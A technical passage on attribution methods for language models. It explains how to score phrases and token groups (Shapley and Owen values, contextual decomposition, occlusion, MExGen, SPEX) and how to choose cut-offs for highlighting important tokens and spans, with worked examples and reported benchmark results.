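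Scoring groups of tokens can remove the error completely. Groups may overlap, and a group's score counts only while all its members are present. "Not bad" needs a score of −1 for "bad" and +2 for the pair. Deleting "not" removes the +2, so the total falls by 2. Deleting "bad" removes both scores, so the total falls by 1. Both changes match the model. Weiqiu You and colleagues proved that a polynomial whose terms use $m$ different sets of features needs at most $m$ groups.

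The guarantee depends on grouping the tokens correctly. Treating "New York Times" as a single group with a score of 1 gives no error, but splitting it into "New York" and "Times" brings the error back. A complicated model could also need a group for almost every subset of tokens, which would make the explanation unreadable. The proof supports scoring phrases that match the model's interactions, but a parser chooses phrases without access to those interactions.

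The paper's solution is a new type of model that learns groups of features, makes a separate prediction from each group and adds up the weighted predictions. On a reading-comprehension dataset, its error rate of 36.6% matched the lowest among other models with built-in explanations of this kind. The group scores are faithful because the model uses them to calculate its answer, but they don't show how it uses the features within a group, and they describe the new model rather than the one it was built from.

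### The case for groups in credit scoring

Chen, Chen and Ye (2024) argue for group values on different grounds in *Why Groups Matter*. A lender may use several features to describe late payments, and the score for late payments as a whole should behave sensibly. The paper proposes four requirements for group scores. The Shapley value of a group treated as one player meets all four, the sum of Integrated Gradients scores meets one, and the sum of Shapley values meets none.

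A group's score should not depend on how the lender records the same facts. Suppose a client has 40 payments that are more than three months late and no other late payments. The lender can record the numbers of shorter and longer delays (0 and 40) or the total number of delays and the number of longer ones (40 and 40). The model's prediction is the same either way. One feature outside the group is enough to push the predicted risk close to 1. In the first version, the number of longer delays is also enough, and the Shapley values for late payments sum to 1/2. In the second version, the total is enough too, and the sum rises to 2/3. The group value is 1/2 in both versions.

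Another requirement is that a higher risk inside the group should never lower the group's score. Chen and colleagues tested this with

$$f(x) = \sigma(-10 + 10x_1 + 10x_2 - 10x_3),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ form the group. Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 4 gives these scores:

| Group score | Input (2, 2, 2) | Input (4, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of Shapley values | 1.33 | 1.16 |
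| Sum of Integrated Gradients | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Shapley value as one player | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sums fall because the output is already close to its maximum of 1. At the higher value, $x_1$ can outweigh $x_3$ without $x_2$, so the Shapley value of $x_3$ changes from −1/3 to −1/6. Completeness keeps the total at 1, so the group's sum falls by the same amount. Chen and colleagues call a lower sum absurd for a client with more late payments. The division of credit is correct, but a reader would easily take the lower sum to mean that late payments had become less harmful.

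A similar reversal occurred in a model trained on a public credit dataset. When one payment moved from the 30-day category to the 60-day category, the summed scores for late payments fell with both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, but the total of the Owen values did not fall.

The requirement about rising risk is hard to apply to text, because few words have an agreed order, as lengths of delay do. The requirement about recording the same facts in different ways is easier to apply, because two tokenizers can split one phrase into different numbers of pieces. Chen and colleagues recommend group values whenever features have no single reasonable representation, so an analyst who compares phrase scores across models with different tokenizers has good reason to treat each phrase as one player.

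## Scoring the span directly

Several methods can score a whole span. The simplest removes the span and keeps the rest of the text. Others trace the span's influence through the network, vary the words around it, or divide credit down a tree of phrases. These methods require anywhere from one model run per span to tens of thousands per text, and they do not all measure the same thing.

### Removing the span

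Span occlusion measures the deletion effect by replacing the whole span with padding and running the model again. In the running example, scoring spans A, B and C takes four runs, one on the intact sentence and one for each span. For a handful of spans, this takes less compute than the 20 to 300 gradient steps Integrated Gradients typically needs. It also counts interactions inside the span only once, so the two-word text "not bad" gets +1 rather than the +3 that comes from adding its words' occlusion scores.

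An occlusion score applies only to the sentence from which the analyst deleted the span. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "interesting" in "not interesting". Removing the word makes the sentence less negative, so occlusion gives it a negative score. The score correctly measures the effect of the deletion, but a reader could easily conclude that the model treats "interesting" as a criticism.

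### Following the span through the network

Contextual decomposition leaves the text unchanged and tracks the span's contribution inside the model. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed it for LSTMs, recurrent networks that were standard in language processing before transformers. Leaving aside the network's constant bias terms, it works as follows:

1. Split every internal vector into $\beta$, which comes only from the phrase, and $\gamma$, which involves any other word. At the input, a word's vector goes entirely into $\beta$ if the word is in the phrase and entirely into $\gamma$ if it is not.
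2. Where the network multiplies two vectors, expand the product. The term $\beta_a\beta_b$ stays with the phrase, and every term that contains a $\gamma$ goes to the rest.
3. Where the network applies a curved function $\sigma$, give the phrase its average effect with and without the rest:

$$\beta' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\beta+\gamma)-\sigma(\gamma)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(\beta)-\sigma(0)\big].$$

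4. Multiply the final $\beta$ by the output weights to get the phrase's score.

Scoring each phrase takes one modified pass through the network. The analyst needs access to the model's weights and a rule for every type of layer.

The third step reintroduces the influence of context. If $\sigma$ is the tanh function and $\beta = 1$, then $\beta'$ is 0.76 when $\gamma = 0$, 0.40 when $\gamma = 2$ and 0.48 when $\gamma = -2$. The same phrase therefore gets different scores in different sentences, although the method is meant to isolate the phrase. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) describes the decomposition as only an approximation of a phrase's effect.

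Murdoch and colleagues also used the method to measure negation, by subtracting the scores of the negation and of the words it negates from the score of the whole phrase. The same subtraction on the outputs for "not bad" and for each word alone gives $1 - 0 - (-1) = 2$, the interaction found in the previous section. On film reviews, the interaction scores for phrases such as "isn't a bad film" were clearly separate from those for phrases such as "isn't very interesting". With scores from deletion, the two sets overlapped around zero.

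Another test used reviews containing a long phrase whose human label was the opposite of the review's. A score from 0 to 1 measured how well each method separated the positive phrases from the negative ones. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, gradient times input 0.61, deletion 0.58 and Integrated Gradients 0.33. Integrated Gradients phrase scores were sums of word scores, and they were negative for 87% of the positive phrases. These results favour direct scoring over summing Integrated Gradients scores, but the test compared the methods with human labels, not with the LSTM's behaviour.

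### Two properties that Jin and colleagues ask for

Jin and colleagues propose two properties for the score $\phi(p, x)$ of a phrase $p$ in a sentence $x$. Non-additivity means that the score is not the sum of the scores of the phrase's words:

$$\phi(p, x) \neq \sum_{x_i \in p} \phi(x_i, x).$$

Context independence means that $\phi(p, x) = \phi(p, \tilde{x})$ for any other sentence $\tilde{x}$ that contains the phrase $p$. Its purpose is to let us measure what joining two phrases adds, which is the score of the whole minus the scores of the parts. This subtraction makes sense only if neither part's score already includes the influence of the other.

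Anyone who wants to divide up a prediction would reject non-additivity. Sundararajan and colleagues, and Lundberg and Lee, require completeness, so the words' shares have to add up to the phrase's share. The property is also too strong as written, because the sum is the right answer when a model adds a separate effect for each word. It would be enough to say that a phrase's score may differ from the sum of its words' scores.

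Context independence is more contentious. Someone who gets a surprising result for a loan application or film review wants to know how the words in that text affected it. A context-independent method gives "bad" the same score in "not at all bad" and "a bad film". Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the property turns the task into global explanation, which describes a model's average behaviour. They answer that a hierarchy can still explain an individual prediction, because it shows how the score changes as words join into phrases and phrases into clauses. This works well for neighbouring words, but an interaction between distant phrases appears only at the level that contains both, mixed with every other effect at that level.

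### Sampling and Occlusion

To approximate context independence, Jin and colleagues average the deletion effect over many possible surroundings. Their Sampling and Occlusion algorithm has three steps:

1. Mask the words next to the phrase and use a language model to sample replacements for them.
2. For each set of replacements, run the classifier once with the phrase and once with padding in its place.
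3. Average the differences.

For $K$ sampled contexts $c_1, \dots, c_K$, the score is

$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(c_k, p) - s(c_k, \text{padding})\big],$$

where $s$ is the model's output. Jin and colleagues sampled ten neighbouring words 20 times, so each phrase took 40 runs of the classifier.

Suppose deleting "not at all bad" lowers the positive-review score by 0.15 beside "warm and funny", by 0.30 beside "set in modern Rome" and by 0.45 beside "long and noisy". The average over these three contexts is 0.30. Ordinary occlusion would give only 0.15, because "warm and funny" in the original sentence keeps the score high. The average still depends on which contexts are used. The language model samples words that fit the phrase, so "not at all bad" will probably appear beside praise more often than beside complaints.

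Jin and colleagues tested the algorithm on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. People had rated the sentiment of each phrase in a sentence's parse tree. The table gives the correlation between these ratings and each method's phrase scores for a BERT model and an LSTM.

| Method | How it scores a phrase | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling and Occlusion | Average deletion effect over sampled contexts | 0.66 | 0.56 |
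| GradSHAP | Additive word scores from gradients | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Direct Feed | Output for the phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Span occlusion | Deletion effect in the original sentence | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Contextual decomposition | Tracked contribution inside the network | 0.31 | 0.47 |

GradSHAP, the additive method, did better on BERT than three of the four methods in the table that score the phrase directly, so treating a phrase as a unit does not guarantee closer agreement with people. Direct Feed, which runs the model once per phrase, matched Sampling and Occlusion on the LSTM but fell well behind it on BERT. Sampling the neighbouring words worked much better than replacing them with padding.

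These correlations measure plausibility, meaning agreement with people, rather than faithfulness to the model. The ratings describe the sentiment of a phrase, not its effect on BERT's prediction, so they suit a method that averages out the context. If BERT used a phrase in a way that no person would, a faithful score would lower the correlation. In a separate study, participants ranked Sampling and Occlusion's displays above GradSHAP's as a reason to trust the model, but that ranking also measures people's impressions.

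### Dividing credit down a tree

PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default method for text, computes Owen values over a tree of token clusters. Monteiro Paes and colleagues could not find a paper describing the method, but the underlying calculation is simple. At the top of the tree, the text has two halves, $L$ and $R$. With $u(S)$ again standing for the target when only the tokens in $S$ are present, the credit of the left half is

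$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[u(L)-u(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[u(L \cup R)-u(R)\big].$$

The right half gets the rest. The algorithm then splits each half the same way and averages over whether the other half is present. If it reaches its limit on model runs before it has separated all the tokens, those left in the same cluster get equal scores.

Each further level doubles both the number of clusters and the number of contexts for each cluster. For a balanced tree with $n$ tokens, the full calculation takes about $\tfrac{2}{3}n^2$ runs. That is 172 runs for 16 tokens, compared with 65,536 for exact Shapley values over every subset. The saving depends on using the tree's grouping of tokens. If the first split in a longer text falls between "not at" and "all bad", no cluster smaller than the whole text contains "not at all bad", so the phrase's score is again the sum of its parts' scores.

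Integrated Directional Gradients (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) uses gradients to score phrases in a parse tree. It takes the derivative of the output in the direction that moves only the phrase's tokens from the baseline towards the input, and averages this derivative along the straight line for the whole text. Without rescaling, the result would be the sum of the tokens' Integrated Gradients scores, because a derivative along a combined direction is the sum of the derivatives along its parts. The method's scores differ from that sum because it normalises the directions and builds a phrase's score from terms for the phrase and the smaller phrases inside it. All the phrases can share the same gradients, so the method takes about as much computation as Integrated Gradients. It never runs the model with the phrase removed, so its score does not directly measure the effect of deleting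 the phrase.

### From sentences to phrases with MExGen

Scoring every phrase in a long document can take thousands of runs. MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, saves runs by looking closely only at the sentences that seem to matter:

1. Score every sentence as a unit.
2. Rescale the scores to lie between −1 and 1, and select up to three sentences whose absolute score exceeds a threshold. The thresholds in the summarization experiments ranged from 0.3 to 0.5. For question answering, MExGen selected only the top sentence.
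3. Divide the selected sentences into phrases or words, keep the other sentences whole, and score all these units again.

MExGen can use three scoring algorithms. Leave-one-out removes each unit separately and takes one run per unit. L-SHAP averages the effect of removing a unit over cases in which up to two of its near neighbours are also missing. Adjacent units share many of these cases, so about nine distinct runs per unit are enough. C-LIME removes up to three units at a time and fits a linear model to the results, using ten runs per unit. Because most of the text stays in place, its estimates are more relevant to the original input than those of ordinary LIME, which removes any number of units and by default uses thousands of runs regardless of text length.

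For a document of 40 sentences with 20 words each, C-LIME would need 8,000 runs to score all 800 words. With MExGen, C-LIME needs 400 runs to score the sentences. If MExGen then splits three sentences into four phrases each, the second round has 49 units and takes 490 runs, for a total of 890.

The shortcut can miss a sentence in which strong effects cancel. If one phrase raises the target by 0.60 and another lowers it by 0.58, the sentence may score close to zero and never reach the second round. MExGen allows an analyst who expects mixed evidence to choose some sentences by hand.

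Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on news summaries and on questions about short passages. They removed the highest-scoring units first, continuing until 20% of the tokens were gone, and measured throughout how far the output moved from the original. Higher values in the table mean the method found more influential text, but values are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset and model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
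|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe C-LIME as consistently the best, but L-SHAP tied with it in one row and beat it in another. PartitionSHAP was far behind on DistilBart, but the gaps on the two larger models were small. PartitionSHAP also chose its own clusters, so some of the difference may come from the units rather than the scoring. LIME in the Captum library used the same units as MExGen, and MExGen found more influential text in the one setting where the researchers could compare them. The test favors methods that measure the effect of removing a few units, as all three MExGen algorithms do. The models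 date from 2023 or earlier.

People saw less difference in a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners. They perceived C-LIME's explanations of DistilBart summaries as more faithful than L-SHAP's, but not significantly more or less faithful than PartitionSHAP's. Multi-level explanations received 56% of preferences and sentence-level ones 44%, which was also not a significant difference. The extra runs for phrases are therefore hard to justify if readers only need to find the right sentence.

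### Perturbing whole words in speech

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, compared two ways to score a word, by combining fine-grained scores and by perturbing the whole word. They trained nine versions of the speech model wav2vec2 that differed only in their random seeds. The versions had near-perfect accuracy and almost always gave the same answers, so a reliable attribution method should highlight similar parts of a recording for each. For each of the 36 pairs of versions, they measured what share of the top 20% of positions the two had in common.

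Three of the tasks were to identify the action, object or location in a spoken command, such as which device to turn on. Although these tasks depend on particular words, agreement never rose above 0.6 for any method when Shen and colleagues averaged fine-grained scores over each word. When they removed whole words from the recording instead, agreement on these tasks was "much higher", though the paper shows the values only in a plot. The location task improved less than the other two. For recognising a speaker's identity or gender, where the clues can be spread over the whole recording, neither approach was consistently reliable.

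Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because a tiny slice of sound has a very small and noisy effect. Their perturbation methods changed slices as short as 10 milliseconds, and neighbouring slices carry much the same information. Averaging the scores of many slices does not recover the effect of losing the whole word. A token usually carries more information than 10 milliseconds of sound, so the problem is probably milder in a short text. It could well return in a long document, where deleting any one token barely changes the output.

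Agreement between versions shows that a method is reliable but not that it is faithful, since a method that always highlighted the first word would score perfectly. The comparison also assumes that all nine versions rely on the same words.

### Finding interactions in long inputs

All the methods so far need a list of spans or a tree. If the analyst does not know which words work together, the number of candidate sets grows very quickly with their size. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches these sets without testing each one, relying on the observation that only a few interactions usually matter.

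SPEX writes the model's output for any set $S$ of remaining words as a sum of Fourier coefficients, one for each set $T$ of words:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T).$$

For the two-word text "not bad", the coefficients are 0 for the empty set, −½ for "not", 0 for "bad" and +½ for the pair. Multiplying the last by 4 recovers the interaction of +2. In a long text, most coefficients are close to zero, and SPEX finds the large ones in three steps:

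1. Choose patterns of masked words so that the outputs combine the coefficients into a limited number of groups. Many groups then contain only one large coefficient.
2. Shift the patterns in a planned way. The sign of each large coefficient changes according to which words are in its set, so the sequence of signs works like a coded message that identifies the set. SPEX reads it with an algorithm for correcting transmission errors.
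3. Use the recovered coefficients to build a simple function that predicts the model's output for any selection of words.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 features and interactions among up to five of them. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the input length, so 1,000 features need about one and a half times as many.

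ProxySPEX needs fewer model runs than SPEX because it also uses the fact that when a set of words has a large coefficient, the subsets with one word removed usually do too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, this held for more than 80% of those subsets. ProxySPEX runs the model on random selections of words and trains an ensemble of decision trees to predict the outputs. It then extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest; about 200 are enough. It matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs, but total computing time fell only three- to fivefold.

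SPEX and ProxySPEX both predicted the outputs for masked texts better than a linear model with one score per feature, by up to 20% for SPEX and about 15% to 25% for ProxySPEX. Kang and colleagues use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show what the linear model misses. Methods that score single words assign separate scores to "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies their combination. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found was among the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

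SPEX can fail when many interactions matter, and ProxySPEX does worse when large sets have no important subsets. Their random masks also remove about half the words on average, so accurate predictions for these broken texts do not guarantee an accurate account of small changes to the original. C-LIME avoids this by removing only a few units at a time. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets. It also questions the comparison with human annotations, since people marked a flat list of evidence while SPEX returns combinations.

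### When direct scoring is worth its cost

| Method | What the score describes | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Span occlusion | Deletion effect in this text | 1 run per span, plus 1 |
| Contextual decomposition | Estimated contribution of the phrase by itself | 1 modified pass per span |
| Sampling and Occlusion | Average deletion effect in likely contexts | 40 runs per span |
| PartitionSHAP | Share of the total credit | $\tfrac{2}{3}n^2$ runs for a full tree of $n$ tokens |
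| Integrated Directional Gradients | Combined gradient terms for a phrase and its parts | 20 to 300 gradient steps for all spans |
| MExGen with C-LIME | Estimated effect of removing a unit | 10 runs per unit in each round |
| SPEX | Interactions among any words | 20,000 runs for 100 words |
| ProxySPEX | Interactions among any words | About a tenth of SPEX |

Occlusion is nearly always worth running on a few spans chosen in advance. It takes less compute than most token scores, and a large gap between the deletion effect and the summed score shows that the sum does not predict the effect of removing the phrase. A text of 100 words has only 5,050 contiguous spans, so testing every one takes about as many runs as the largest budget in the ProxySPEX experiments. Searching for interactions is worth the compute when the important words may be far apart, or when there are too many possible combinations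 to test.

Sampling and Occlusion is worth 40 runs per phrase for learning how a classifier usually treats an expression, for example before using the classifier on thousands of reviews. It is unsuitable for settling a dispute about one review, because it averages the phrase's effect over other contexts. MExGen suits long documents. It also suits models that return only text, because it can compare the outputs themselves instead of their probabilities.

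Token sums are better when a chart must account for the whole prediction and the analyst already has complete token scores. If sums and deletion effects rank the spans in the same order on a sample of texts, sums are also good enough for the rest. Checking this on 50 texts with three spans each takes 200 runs.

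## Choosing a cut-off for important tokens and spans

Most explanations show only part of what an attribution method produces. A highlighted review, for example, marks only some words, so the analyst needs a cut-off, a value or rank above which a token or span counts as important. Two reasonable cut-offs can produce quite different explanations from the same scores.

### Common rules applied to the same 19 scores

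Top-$k$ keeps the $k$ highest scores in every text. A share of the length, such as 20%, gives longer texts longer explanations. A quantile rule sets a value instead, so that about a fifth of the scores should reach the 80th percentile. Other rules calculate a value from the average, such as the mean $\mu$ plus a multiple $\lambda$ of the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\tau = \mu + \lambda\sigma.$$

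A contiguous rule keeps the run of $k$ neighbouring tokens with the highest total. In the running example, $\mu = 0.049$ and $\sigma = 0.202$, which gives these results:

| Rule | Cut-off | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | Third place | "not", "warm", "funny" |
| Top 20% of the length | Fourth place | The same three and one word from span C |
| 80th percentile, ties included | 0.06 | The same three and all of span C |
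| Mean of all scores | 0.049 | The same three and all of span C |
| Mean of the positive scores | 0.117 | "not", "warm", "funny" |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.25 | "not" |
| Best run of three tokens | None | "not at all" |

Selecting the top fifth of the 19 tokens means selecting four, since 3.8 rounds up. "Not", "warm" and "funny" score highest, and the seven words of span C tie for fourth. A program that breaks ties by position would highlight "in", although the next six words have the same score. The 80th percentile falls on the same tie, so ten tokens pass if a score equal to the cut-off counts and three pass if it doesn't. Real scores rarely tie exactly, but small differences between nearly equal scores can still decide which tokens are selected.

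*Precedent-Informed Reasoning* (2026), a paper on shortening language models' reasoning, sets the cut-off at the 80th percentile by default and offers the mean plus one standard deviation as an alternative. It sets separate cut-offs for tokens and longer segments, which is sensible because their scores can have very different ranges.

Cut-offs based on the standard deviation are sensitive to extreme scores. If "not" scored 0.22 instead of 0.62, the cut-off would fall from 0.25 to 0.19, and "warm" would also pass with its unchanged score of 0.20.

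A fixed cut-off such as 0.1 has a different weakness because its effect depends on the scale of the scores. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) checks AI-written descriptions of heat maps against the underlying scores. Its score threshold for a "significant" token, which is not a test of statistical significance, is 0.16 in one example and 0.08 in another.

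### The best contiguous run

The best run of three tokens, "not at all", has a total of +0.70 but leaves out "bad", so a reader cannot see what the sentence negates. Longer runs do not solve this. With four tokens, the best run is "is not at all", because adding "is" leaves the total unchanged, while adding "bad" lowers it by 0.58. With six, it is "The film is not at all". With seven, the best run is "warm and funny in the second half", at +0.64, which shares no words with the best run of six. Without a length limit, the best run would go from "not" to "story", covering 15 of the 19 tokens.

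The requirement that tokens be adjacent could also discard useful information. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, tested this with a procedure called FRESH:

1. Train a classifier and score each token by its attention weight or gradient.
2. Keep either the top-$k$ tokens or the best run of $k$ tokens.
3. Train a new classifier that sees only the text that was kept.

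The table gives the new classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on film-review sentences (SST), news topics (AG News), medical abstracts (Evidence Inference), full film reviews (Movies) and reading comprehension (MultiRC). FRESH kept 10% to 30% of each text.

| Scores and rule | SST | AG News | Evidence Inference | Movies | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, top-$k$ | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
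| Attention, best run | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Gradient, top-$k$ | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Gradient, best run | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Jain and colleagues write that top-$k$ seems to perform slightly better. But in these ten comparisons, the best contiguous run of words wins five, loses three and ties two, so keeping the words together does not clearly hurt performance.

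Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, got a more one-sided result with three versions of an older kind of model, in which one part learns to select words and another learns to classify from them. Top-$k$ beat the best run of consecutive words in all 15 comparisons, and on one set of film reviews the gap in F1 ranged from 0.02 to 0.19. One likely reason for the difference from FRESH is that the length restriction applied to these models only at test time, whereas FRESH trained its final classifier on the same kind of excerpt it was tested on. Neither experiment shows which words an existing classifier used, because both depend on models built to read excerpts.

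People find contiguous text easier to read. Jain and colleagues took excerpts from 100 texts per task and showed each excerpt to three people, who guessed the label and rated readability from 1 to 5.

| Excerpt | Movies, correct | Movies, readability | MultiRC, correct | MultiRC, readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH, best run | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| FRESH, top-$k$ | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |
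| Random run | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
| Random tokens | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |

A random run was nearly as readable as one chosen by FRESH, so most of the readability comes from keeping neighbouring words together. Random runs also revealed the verdict of 84% of the film reviews, which suggests that almost any long passage from a review is informative.

SPECTRA offers a compromise between separate tokens and a single run. It sets a limit on the number of tokens and rewards the selection of neighbours. If $z_i$ is 1 for a selected token and 0 otherwise, the selection maximises

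$$\sum_i a_i z_i + \sum_i r_{i,i+1}\, z_i z_{i+1},$$

where $a_i$ is the token's score and $r_{i,i+1}$ is the reward for keeping two neighbours. With a limit of four tokens and a reward of 0.1 for every pair, the running example gives "not" and "warm and funny". The word "and" adds only 0.02 itself but earns two rewards. If the reward exceeds 0.32, the selection collapses into the single run "is not at all". A dynamic program can find the best selection in time proportional to the text's length times the token limit, so the rule is practical for ordinary attribution scores too.

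On beer reviews, SPECTRA's selections matched human highlights with an F1 score of 0.61, compared with at most 0.42 for the three older models. The human highlights covered whole sentences, which favours any method that keeps words together. On hotel reviews, SPECTRA scored 0.37, about the same as the best of the three, while another model, HardKuma, scored 0.52.

### Cutting tokens first or scoring spans first

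To select spans, an analyst can apply a cut-off to the token scores and then merge the surviving tokens, or score the spans first and apply the cut-off to those scores. The order can change which spans are selected, even with the same cut-off rule. In the running example, a cut-off at the mean of the positive token scores keeps "not", "warm" and "funny". Marking every span that contains one of these words gives "not at all bad" and "warm and funny". If we first sum the token scores within each span, the mean of the positive span scores is 0.31, and a cut-off there keeps "warm and funny" and "in the second half of the story".

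Applying the cut-off to individual words before summing finds places with strong individual words, which suits a search for trigger words. Summing first finds passages that account for much of the total. This is better for explaining how much each passage contributed, because cutting first discards all seven scores of 0.06 before they can be added up.

Statistical cut-offs can be unreliable when there are few spans. The three span sums have a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so a cut-off of the mean plus one standard deviation is 0.45, and no span passes. With so few spans, it is usually better to show all the scores or just the highest. *RCStat* (2025), which traces generated text back to parts of a prompt, scores every candidate span and keeps only the best one.

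Taking the mean of the top $k$ scores also drops tokens before combining the remaining scores. In one test from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, keeping only the ten highest token scores in each training document raised the share of relevant documents retrieved from 0.01 to 0.30. Adding log-odds terms raised it to 1.00.

**Merging across gaps.** *HARE* (Newman-Griffis and Fosler-Lussier, 2019) highlights passages about patients' mobility in clinical notes. It treats each unbroken series of tokens at or above the cut-off as a segment, then joins segments separated by no more than a chosen number of tokens. With a cut-off of 0.117 and a maximum gap of one, the running example gives two segments, "not" and "warm and funny". With a maximum gap of four, everything from "not" to "funny" becomes one segment, including "bad", which scores −0.58. HARE's scores cannot be negative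 because they are probabilities of relevance from a trained model. For signed attribution scores, a merging rule should also prevent segments from being joined across a strongly negative token.

HARE can also smooth the scores before applying the cut-off. It uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the most probable sequence of "relevant" and "irrelevant" labels, given the token scores and how often one label follows the other in annotated notes. With features from BERT, smoothing raised precision from 55.3% to 62.3% and lowered recall from 93.8% to 90.8%. Attribution studies rarely have annotated texts for estimating how often the labels change, so gap merging is easier to apply.

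**Searching for snippets.** Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, turn token scores into short written explanations, which requires choosing a few words to mention. They use two searches that slide a window across the text:

- **Convolution search** tests combinations of at least two tokens in the window, but never the whole window. The tokens need not be adjacent. In a window of three, it tests the first two tokens, the last two, and the outer pair.
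- **Span search** tests contiguous blocks with an odd number of tokens, centred in the window.

A candidate passes if its average score exceeds the average of the most important $n$% of tokens. A stricter version also requires it to exceed a value based on the standard deviation. In the running example, the top ten tokens average 0.142. "Warm and funny" averages 0.133, so it just fails. Convolution search can skip "and", and the remaining pair averages 0.19 and passes if only the selected words count towards the length.

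Feldhus and colleagues then join neighbouring tokens from the best candidates. This can extend a phrase in the wrong direction. In the example, "film is not", "is not at" and "not at all" all pass, and joining them gives "film is not at all", which again leaves out "bad".

To choose among the joined phrases, they use coverage, which is the selected tokens' share of the total attribution, ignoring signs. In the running example, "Film is not at all" covers 0.70 of the 2.10 total, or 33%, while "not at all bad" covers 61%. Coverage is worth reporting with any cut-off because it shows how much the explanation leaves out. For example, "not", "warm" and "funny" together cover 48% of the total.

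In a study with ten participants, people rated the written explanations from these searches slightly easier to understand than heat maps when the texts were film reviews (4.67 versus 4.35 out of 7 on average) and slightly harder when they were news articles (4.90 versus 5.02). For film reviews, participants guessed the model's prediction slightly better from heat maps, and for news they did about equally well with both. The study compared ways of displaying scores, so it doesn't show that either search finds better spans than top-$k$.

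**Requiring a share of the tokens.** *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* counts a document as a source for a statement if its contribution passes a score cut-off for at least a set percentage of the statement's tokens. Applied to spans, this rule prevents one high-scoring word from deciding the result. If at least half of a span's tokens must score above 0.05, "warm and funny" passes with two of three and "in the second half of the story" with seven of seven, while "not at all bad" fails with one of four. If the score cut-off is 0.1, only "warm and funny" passes.

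Comparisons between token and span explanations also need to allow for length. In the running example, the top three tokens are three words, but the top three spans contain 14. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts the distinct tokens in the top span explanations and selects the same number with the token methods. Without this adjustment, spans could look more influential simply because removing them deletes more text.

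### One selected token marks the span

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, question whether analysts should combine token scores at all. They used six methods to explain a DistilBERT model's natural language inference predictions on 9,842 sentence pairs. They compared the four highest-scoring tokens because annotators had highlighted an average of about four words per pair.

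The methods ranked different kinds of word highest. Punctuation made up about 10% of the top tokens for Gradient × Input and for both versions of Integrated Gradients (with and without a final multiplication by the input). The plain gradient, LIME and PartitionSHAP selected less punctuation, and their mix of word types was closer to that of human annotators. Twenty-five of the 36 statistical comparisons between the two groups showed a significant difference, and none of the comparisons within a group did.

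Nearly every sentence ends with a full stop, so the model is unlikely to use it as a clue. Kamp and colleagues suggest that some methods may find roughly where the important information is, but not the exact word. Phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", show a similar pattern. The plain gradient selected the noun 99% of the time, but in nearly half of those cases Gradient × Input selected the determiner.

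Kamp and colleagues conclude that it is "questionable whether score aggregation of any kind is a sensible approach". They instead mark a span as important if it contains at least one selected token. If one method selects "the" and another selects "ships", the two methods therefore agree on the span "the ships".

Attribution methods can highlight different tokens in the same phrase, which is a good reason to compare them by phrase but a weaker argument against summing scores. If one method gives a score of 0.5 to "the" and another gives it to "ships", the phrase has the same sum and mean under both. Marking a span as important because one token passes the cut-off discards the size of the scores and favours long spans. It would also mark "not at all bad" because of "not" without showing the opposing score of "bad".

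Kamp and colleagues also let the number of selected tokens vary. They select a token if its score is higher than both its neighbours' scores and above the mean for the text. The comparison with neighbours stops several adjacent words from counting as separate signals. In the running example, this rule selects "not", "warm" and "funny". It cannot select any word from span C, which has the largest sum, because no word there scores higher than both its neighbours.

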